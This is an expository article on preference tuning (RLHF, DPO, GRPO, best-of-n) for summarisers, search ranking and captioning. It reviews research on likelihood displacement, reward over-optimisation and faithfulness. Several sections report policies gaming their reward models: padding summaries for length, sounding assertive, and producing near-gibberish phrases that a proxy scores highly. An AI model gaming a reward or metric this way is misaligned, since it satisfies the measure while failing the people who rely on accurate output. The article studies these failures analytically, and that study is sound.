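# Preference tuning beyond chatbots: summarisation, search ranking and image captioning

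## How preference tuning works, and what changes outside chat

Preference tuning trains generative models on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two outputs for the same input, and training then makes outputs like the better one more probable and outputs like the worse one less probable. The method doesn't depend on conversation, though it is best known as a final stage in training chatbots. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use on text, speech and images. Developers also apply it to systems that summarise documents, order search results or write captions for pictures and video.

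Unlike small talk, a summary must be true to its article and a caption to its image. An output is *faithful* when its source supports everything in it, and a *hallucination* is content that the source contradicts or does not support. The person whose preferences guide the training may have skimmed the article or never seen it. The data then record which summary that person liked, and a fluent but inaccurate summary can be chosen over an accurate one.

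### From comparisons to a score

Take a newspaper article about a town council that voted six to five to postpone closing a library until spring. A language model writes two summaries:

- A: "The council voted narrowly to delay closing the library until spring."
- B: "The council voted to close the library."

An annotator reads the article and prefers summary A to summary B. The two summaries and the annotator's choice form a *preference pair*, with A as the chosen output and B as the rejected one.

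*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports two findings that favour comparisons over marks out of ten. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are still noisy, so any account of people's choices has to allow for chance. When the researchers chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time.

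The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that a higher score makes a win more likely without guaranteeing it:

> P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A wins with probability 0.69. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability.

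Nobody can observe the scores, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common construction: start from the language model and add a layer on top that outputs a single number. For each pair the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

> loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

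With the scores above and A as the winner, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would be 1.17, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order.

This is an efficient way to use human judgment, but it discards the annotators' reasons. Suppose 69 annotators in 100 prefer A because it is accurate, and 31 prefer B because it is short. The best fit is a score difference of 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if all 100 had ignored the article and 69 of them happened to like longer sentences.

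### Reward with a penalty for drifting

The next step trains the summariser itself. In this setting researchers call it the *policy*, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given input. It starts as a copy of the *reference model*, π₀, which has usually learned the task from worked examples. The training objective is

> average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that divergence. Because a model emits text in discrete pieces, developers cannot optimise this objective by differentiating through the output. They have generally used reinforcement learning instead, in which the model samples outputs,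 receives scores and adjusts. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that moves far enough from such text will find odd outputs that score higher than they should. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compares two policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. The first was trained against a reward model that had learned only from the original model's outputs. For the second, the researchers kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. Labellers preferred the second policy 71% of the time, and the first often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the paper's simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, the fresh comparisons made little difference.

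The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

> π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible output, so that the probabilities add up to one. The reason takes one line of algebra. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

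In the library example, suppose the reference model is twice as likely to write B as A. With β = 0.5, the reward difference of 0.8 multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.8/0.5), or 4.95, so the tuned model is about two and a half times as likely to write A as B. With β = 0.1, the factor is nearly 3,000. With β = 2, it is only 1.49, so B, the false summary, is still more likely than A.

The penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it does not correct any faults that model may have. The formula also shows that if the reward model gives an invented detail the same score as a true one, the optimal policy produces the two in the same proportion as the reference model.

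### Direct preference optimisation

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible summary, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on preferences without it, and without a separate reward model. Take the logarithm of the optimal-policy formula and solve for the reward:

> r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both summaries answer the same input, so both carry the same β log Z, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, and the reward-model loss becomes the loss of *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO:

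> loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. (The match with the probability above is a coincidence.) Suppose that after some updates, with β = 0.5, the log-ratio is +0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. The policy now gives A 1.82 times its original probability and B 0.67 times. The margin inside σ is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

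The next update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight proportional to σ(−margin). The weight for this pair is 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. A pair that the policy still had in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, would get 0.88. Training therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

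DPO needs less memory than classic RLHF. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count two models in memory during training instead of four. But they also note that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, never tests its own new outputs, and copes worse than RLHF with mislabelled pairs and unfamiliar inputs.

### A falling loss with a less likely winner

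The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred summary becomes less likely. If the log-ratio is −0.2 for A and −2.2 for B, the margin is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 and the loss is 0.31, lower than the 0.47 in the previous example. Yet the policy is now 18% less likely to write A than it was before training, and 89% less likely to write B. Probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability has gone to summaries that no annotator compared. One of them could be C: "The council voted unanimously to delay closing the library until spring."

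Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in the largest drop. This was harmless because variants such as "yes" gained the lost probability. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

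In their analysis, the more similar the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected outputs, the more probability the chosen one tends to lose. This is a problem for faithfulness, because the most useful pairs for teaching accuracy are summaries that differ in one fact, and by this reasoning those pairs are the most likely to show this effect. Similarity may not be the only cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the state of the model before preference training.

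In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of the untuned model. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen summaries whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. This looks like *over-optimisation*, in which training keeps improving its own target while the outputs get worse. The experiment does not isolate displacement as the cause, though, because the policy was also drifting in other ways under a weak penalty (β = 0.01). The replacement loss they propose held steady at about 51%, so it avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the untuned model.

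*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO lowered a 14-billion-parameter vision-language model's score on POPE from 88.48 to 86.89. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. The paper attributes the drop to displacement, in which making a wrong description less likely also makes the correct words it shares with the right description less likely. The paper's training curves show a milder effect than the "collapse" it describes. The chosen outputs gained probability early in training and later lost much of that gain, but they still finished with a higher probability than under the reference model.

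A common fix is to add a second term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen output. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses such a term, and the implicit reward of chosen outputs hardly moved while that of rejected outputs dropped to −14.2. The paper has no run without the term, so it is unclear whether the term caused this. In an experiment on refusing unsafe requests, Razin and colleagues got better results by deleting the pairs whose chosen and rejected outputs were most similar. A developer who wants a summariser to get individual facts right may be reluctant to delete those pairs, since the two summaries may differ in only one fact.

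### Sampling several outputs at once

DeepSeek's researchers introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in 2024. For each input, the policy generates a group of outputs, and a reward model or a rule scores them. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Four summaries of the library article with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 have a mean of 0.6 and advantages of about +1.2, +0.6, −0.4 and −1.4. Training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, with a cap on how much credit any one update can earn by changing an output's probability. The group average replaces the extra network that older methods train to predict how well an output should score. DeepSeek's version penalises divergence from the reference model, while some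 later work, such as *AgentMath* (2025), omits this penalty to encourage exploration. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the size and variety of the group, and that the standard formulation can favour longer outputs. Because each advantage is relative to the group, the best-scoring summary still gets a positive advantage even if all four contain an invented fact.

*Best-of-n selection* generates n candidates, ranks them with a scorer and shows the reader the top one, without training the generator. From the same four summaries, it would return the one that scored 1.2. Every request requires n generations, and the result is limited to what the generator can already produce. If 30% of a model's summaries are faithful, eight independent attempts will include at least one faithful summary 94% of the time, but the reader sees it only if the scorer ranks it first, and a larger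 pool also contains more candidates that the scorer overrates. Developers can make the gain permanent by fine-tuning the model on the top-ranked candidates, which Xiao and colleagues list among the alternatives to reinforcement learning.

### What changes outside chat

All of this applies to other tasks with the same mathematics, whether the input is a question, an article or a photograph. But a preference is evidence of different things in different tasks.

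A summary or caption can be checked against the article or image it describes, which is part of the input. A reward model receives the article along with the summary, so it could in principle learn to make that check, but whether it does depends on what the judges checked. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, summarisers trained on 60,000 comparisons became what the paper calls "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, though not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The paper adds that some labellers may have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the models had adapted to that shortcut.

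Having a source also lets developers create preference pairs without anyone choosing between outputs. For image descriptions, Huang and colleagues used a description by GPT-4o, which had full access to the picture, as the chosen output. They used the model's own description, sometimes written without the picture, as the rejected one. They assume the GPT-4o description is better, but GPT-4o can also misread an image.

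In search, the output may be a ranking rather than text. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating an ordering as a series of picks: the first result is chosen from the full set, the second from those that remain. If three pages score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the probability of that order is 0.58 × 0.62, or 0.36. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO can use such rankings, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes related losses for ordered lists of generated answers. Often a search engine only has to sort existing pages. A model that scores each page is then enough, and the reward-model loss can train it directly, with no generator to keep close to a reference model.

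The third change is the source of feedback. A search engine or video site has few annotators but many users, and it can log what they click, how long they stay and what they share. These signals are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for usefulness. A user who clicks has not compared two outputs side by side, and has probably not seen most of the alternatives. Users also tend to click whatever is at the top of the page, and training on those clicks can amplify this bias.

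| Feedback source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | Which output a careful reader prefers under written instructions | Errors that they do not check against the source, or lack the knowledge to spot |
| Experts | Errors of substance in their own field | Most of the data, because their time is scarce; how lay readers understand the text |
| AI judges | Differences between outputs, and from the source if the prompt includes it, at large scale | Errors that the judging model would make itself; whether the output helped anyone |
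| Automatic metrics | One fixed property, such as word overlap with a reference summary | Everything outside that property, including which facts matter |
| User behaviour | What real users do with the outputs they see | Outputs that they never saw; their reasons; whether the output is true to its source |

Some of the gaps in the table are easier to narrow than others. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini as a judge, they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and checked that the competing models wrote at similar length, because AI judges can favour answers that are longer or in a particular position. Neither control helps if Gemini misreads the picture. Researchers can give annotators the article and enough time to read it, but there is no equivalent fix for click logs, because a user who clicked on a summary may never open the document behind it.

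Testing a model on the same kind of feedback that trained it hides flaws in that feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls relying on its own labellers for evaluation "perilous", because a high win rate shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what people care about. The paper includes samples so that readers can judge the output for themselves.

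## Summaries trained on human comparisons

Most later work on preference-tuned summaries builds on two experiments at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* produced the sentence-copying models described above. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected the comparisons much more carefully and trained models that mostly wrote their own sentences (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

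### Copying and accuracy in the first experiment

The 2019 models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. The researchers called this worrisome because they did not think the summaries were that good.

They then checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of the 30 news summaries, while a model trained only on human-written examples was accurate in 8 and 19. A third model, trained on the human-written examples and then on the comparisons, was accurate in 11 and 20. It copied whole sentences far less often than the copying model (6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news). Preference training made summaries much more accurate when it taught the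 model to copy. When the model paraphrased, the gain was three summaries in 30 on Reddit and one in 30 on news, which could easily be chance.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* attributes most of the problem to data quality. The researchers collected labels continuously while the model trained, so by the time they noticed a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's judgments.

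### How the 2020 study collected comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues started from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They removed duplicates, unsuitable topics and low-quality posts, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 20 to 35 words. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The researchers avoided training on news because an article's opening sentences already summarise it so well.

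"Learning to summarize from human feedback" defines a good summary by how faithfully it conveys a Reddit post to someone who can read only the summary. Labellers judged six qualities, giving more weight to those earlier in the list: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might not notice. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

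Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The 46% from 2019 isn't directly comparable, because those labellers chose among four summaries rather than two. Labellers' estimated agreement with researchers over the whole training set was 73%. A majority vote of three labellers would have raised it by several points, but the team usually bought one label per pair to get more pairs. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement with one another rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from details that one reader missed, though discussion also encourages people to conform.

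In one comparison in the paper, four labellers preferred an inaccurate summary and three preferred an accurate one. The post is by a woman planning her wedding, who writes that her mother left when she was 14 and that she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a dress. The inaccurate summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never says. The accurate one says she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, but it omits most of the post. The researchers picked this case out of ten to illustrate the trade-off, so it is not typical. But when each pair gets only one label, whether training favours the accurate summary or the inaccurate one in such a case depends on which labeller sees it.

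### Three training steps

The procedure has three steps, which can repeat:

1. Sample summaries of a post from several sources, including the current policy, the original supervised model and the poster's own summary. Labellers pick the better of two.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It starts as a copy of the supervised summariser and has the design and loss described earlier.
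3. Train the policy to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for diverging from the supervised model. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and the penalty weight β was 0.05.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons over several rounds. More than 8,000 of these compared two summaries from the same preference-tuned policy, so the final reward model's training data included the kind of text that training against a reward model produces. Reinforcement learning for the largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days.

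### Results, and the part played by length

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback reached about 70%.

Some of the feedback models' advantage came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and the feedback models learned to write them. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which two models were compared and the log ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting that ratio to zero estimates how often a model would win if both summaries were equally long. With this adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third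 of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The largest model trained on human feedback got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the posters' own summaries. It beat the supervised model on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Across models, coverage scores correlated closely with overall scores.

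The experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than writing example summaries. The comparisons took thousands of hours, so a fair test would also need a supervised model trained on excellent summaries that took the same number of hours to write. The researchers judged this too expensive.

### Transfer to news articles

Without further training, the researchers also tested their Reddit-trained models on articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs news stories with the bullet-point highlights from the original websites. The table shows the labellers' average overall ratings.

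| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Website highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (an 11B model from Google), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

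The feedback model performed nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. Evidently, some of what it learned from feedback on personal posts applies to other kinds of text. But no model in the table matched the first three sentences of the article. Adjusting for length narrowed but did not close the gap between those sentences and the highlights.

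Stiennon and colleagues suspected labeller error, so they examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the highlights. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information not in the article. The highlights had apparently been written for people who had already seen the headline and the page. This makes the 2019 news result less surprising, since some of the human-written summaries that lost to copied sentences were probably unfaithful. Supervised training on such highlights teaches a model to add unsupported details.

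The feedback models also made errors. One article reported that a crying toddler's family had to leave a flight and that the airline defended the decision. The 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", which presented the airline's defence as a finding. The labeller noticed and gave the summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy.

### What the reward model had learned

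The researchers made controlled changes to summaries to see what the reward models responded to. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labellers made a small edit to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. So a reward model trained on overall preferences can detect at least some factual errors.

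The reward model did worse when an edit that improved a summary also made it shorter. It scored these edited summaries above the originals 63% of the time, while people preferred them 76% of the time. During training, a policy can exploit that gap by adding words.

Another test added the question "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The larger reward model scored the altered version higher in about a quarter of cases, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so in about two thirds. The training set was full of relationship problems, where a closing request for advice is usually accurate, so the smaller model had probably learned to reward the phrase whether or not it fit the post.

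Human judgments also become less consistent as the summaries improve. Two labellers agreed on about 71% of pairs written by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model but only 60% of pairs written by the feedback model, although the second estimate is imprecise. Obvious failures are rarer in the better summaries, so a model trained on later comparisons has to learn finer distinctions from noisier labels.

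### Training too hard on the reward

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model stopped being useful. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the supervised summariser, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

Labellers liked the summaries more after light training against the reward model. As training continued, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until the two were anti-correlated.

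The final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from the supervised model. A policy with a divergence of about 250 began its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts, about a colleague who watched Netflix at work and about scars on someone's arms, used many of the same odd phrases and ended with the same plea for help. The policy had apparently learned wording that the reward model scored highly for almost any post. The researchers note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist.

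Metrics that aren't learned can be over-optimised too. When the team used best-of-n selection with ROUGE, an automatic score of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

### How over-optimisation scales

Measuring these curves with people is expensive, because each point needs many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used its labels on pairs of outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Their prompts covered many language tasks, not just summarisation.

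They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score R:

> best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight.) Further optimisation starts to do harm where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

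Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score under best-of-n selection then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n selection, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 candidates per input. With 16 candidates the gold score is already 0.99, or 79% of the maximum. With these values, a developer who samples a few dozen summaries per input would stop well before over-optimisation began. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

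Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The result for the KL penalty is less reassuring, because policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given divergence. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, as stopping training early would. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

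Random error in the proxy can explain part of the shortfall, but not the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

> variance of the true score / (variance of the true score + variance of the noise)

If the true score and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. Under this account, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The gold score did fall, so the proxies' errors must have been of a different kind, such as systematic errors on unusual outputs.

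The gold model was itself a reward model trained on human comparisons, so these curves measure how far a proxy departs from a model of labellers' preferences. If labellers routinely missed invented details, the gold model would probably fail to penalise them, so the gold score could rise while the outputs became less faithful.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries fell with each pass through the data. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed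 the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length also had more influence on smaller models and on those allowed less divergence, which suggests that they learn this easy cue first.

The formulas describe a policy's path as it is optimized against a given reward model, but that reward model depends on how many comparisons its developers collected. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this number as an explicit variable and examines how much divergence a developer should allow for a given number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues' data suggest that a team with 5,000 comparisons should stop optimizing sooner than one with 60,000.

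### Do general preferences improve faithfulness?

All of this concerns how well a model satisfies its labellers. Whether its summaries also become more faithful to the source text depends on how many errors labellers notice and how much weight they give to accuracy when choosing.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), addresses both questions. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A second group marked each text for ten kinds of error, including false statements and unfaithfulness to the input. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while false statements and unfaithfulness lowered the score by much less.

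The second experiment tested whether people notice errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid those instructions from the annotators, and checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and cases of unfaithfulness than the researchers did, and the gap was largest in assertive texts. Crowdworkers also counted more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so a model trained on such scores could learn to sound confident. The evidence that RLHF has this effect is preliminary because it comes from comparing Llama 2 with another company's models, which differ in many other ways.

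These crowdworkers had less training than the OpenAI labellers, and only one of the three text types was a summary. Still, the 2020 paper contains a similar case. A poster's own summary of a dating dilemma scored 4 out of 7 for accuracy and 6 overall, while the post's title, used as a summary, scored 7 for accuracy and 2 overall. These ratings are sensible because a title conveys little, but they also mean that a model can be rated higher overall by covering more of the post less accurately.

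Two later papers measure what happens to faithfulness when models train on general preferences for Reddit summaries. Both propose methods aimed at accuracy and use ordinary preference training as a baseline. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tests GPT-J, the much smaller BART and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their main measure is AlignScore, an automatic score, here from 0 to 100, of how well the source supports a summary. Both also report FactCC, an older automatic test of factual consistency.

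| Paper | Model and method | AlignScore before → after | FactCC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-J, PPO | 89.2 → 83.1 | 64.2 → 54.4 |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-J, DPO | 89.2 → 88.1 | 64.2 → 61.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-J, RLHF | 89.6 → 81.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | BART, RLHF | 84.9 → 73.1 | 43.2 → 41.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | LLaMA, RLHF | 91.4 → 90.2 | 73.7 → 64.1 |

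AlignScore fell in all five rows, but the falls of 6.1 and 8.1 points are two measurements of the same model, because both papers used a public checkpoint of PPO-trained GPT-J that CarperAI had trained. FactCC rose for GPT-J in one paper and fell in the other, and the starting scores differ by a factor of two, which suggests that the papers applied the metric differently. For LLaMA, AlignScore fell by 1.2 points and FactCC by 9.6.

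The DPO result is weak evidence of harm. Choi and colleagues also trained the supervised GPT-J further on human-written summaries, without preference data, and its AlignScore fell to 87.3, slightly below the DPO model's. A decline of about one point may therefore have little to do with preferences. The falls for PPO-trained GPT-J and for BART are too large to dismiss this way.

These results seem to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers rated the feedback models as more accurate than the supervised ones. One explanation is that CarperAI's checkpoint, which follows the OpenAI recipe but comes from a separate training run, may be worse than OpenAI's models. The decoding method is a less likely cause. Choi and colleagues' main figures come from beam search, which tracks several partial summaries at once and tends to produce more faithful text. But AlignScore also fell, from 83.5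 to 75.9, when the models chose the most probable token at each step, as OpenAI's models did.

The judges differ too. OpenAI's labellers could see the post, and their rubric capped the accuracy score at 5 if a summary contained anything, however small, that the post did not support. That is a stricter and more direct test than an automatic score, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that even the best automatic metrics miss subtle errors and sometimes penalise accurate summaries. But the labellers came from the same pool whose preferences had trained the models, so they may have overlooked the same kinds of errors when rating accuracy as when providing the training data. Hosking and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously, though they did not test labellers with this much training.

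The 2020 ratings are good evidence that careful comparisons can improve accuracy along with everything else, but given the later scores, it isn't safe to assume they will. Someone who trains a summariser on general preferences would need to measure its faithfulness separately, ideally by having people not involved in the training check each statement against the source.

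## Building preference pairs that reward faithful summaries

Training on general preferences can make a summariser less faithful, so some researchers build pairs of summaries that differ mainly in accuracy. Paying people to label such pairs is expensive. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries. Most projects therefore get their labels from software and train with DPO.

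### Contrasting two decoding methods

A decoding method turns a language model's token probabilities into text. Besides beam search, the options include greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and random sampling, which draws each token at random from those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more common in a random sample. On average, beam search produces the most faithful summaries of the three and random sampling the least faithful.

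Choi and colleagues turn this average into a labelling rule. They start from a model that has already learned to summarise from human-written examples:

1. For each document, the model writes one summary by beam search and one by random sampling.
2. The beam-search summary becomes the chosen output and the sampled one the rejected output. Nobody reads or scores either.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, one per document. This takes about an hour and a half on a single GPU.

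GPT-J's AlignScore on Reddit posts rose from 89.2 to 91.6, and its FactCC score rose from 64.2 to 72.1. Mistral-7B's AlignScore rose more (87.9 to 92.1), while LLaMA2-7B's barely rose (84.9 to 85.3). On XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, each model gained one or two points. The rejected summaries do help, since fine-tuning Mistral and LLaMA2 on the beam-search summaries alone lowered their AlignScores on Reddit posts by about four points.

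The gains may be small because the pairs are so easy to tell apart. For GPT-J, the researchers generated the rejected summaries at a temperature of 5, which produces near-gibberish. These summaries had an average AlignScore of 25, compared with 89 for the chosen ones, and shared few words with them. A model can learn to distinguish the two without checking any facts. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the gibberish became the chosen output, GPT-J's AlignScore fell only from 89.2 to 87.6. If the model had been learning accuracy from the original labels, reversing them should have lowered the score more.

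Using a greedy summary as the rejected output makes the two summaries in a pair harder to tell apart, but training on these pairs broke the model. AlignScore fell to 52.0, ROUGE-L overlap with human-written summaries fell from 26.7 to 0.9, and the paper's sample output is blank. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two summaries, which would fit likelihood displacement, an effect that tends to be stronger for similar pairs. The labels could also be at fault. Beam search is more faithful on average, but in a particular pair the greedy summary may be the accurate one and still be labelled as rejected.

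The researchers also repeated the procedure for three rounds, taking each round's chosen summaries from the latest model. Faithfulness improved each time, but copying also increased, and copying was how the sentence-copying models of 2019 had achieved accuracy. By the third round, the model's summary of a post about medical careers was the post's title followed by a near-copy of its first sentence.

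### Agreement between weak metrics

Ye and colleagues build pairs that are nearly identical and check each one before labelling it. They take either the two highest-ranked candidates from beam search, or the top candidate and a greedy summary. Two automatic metrics then score both summaries:

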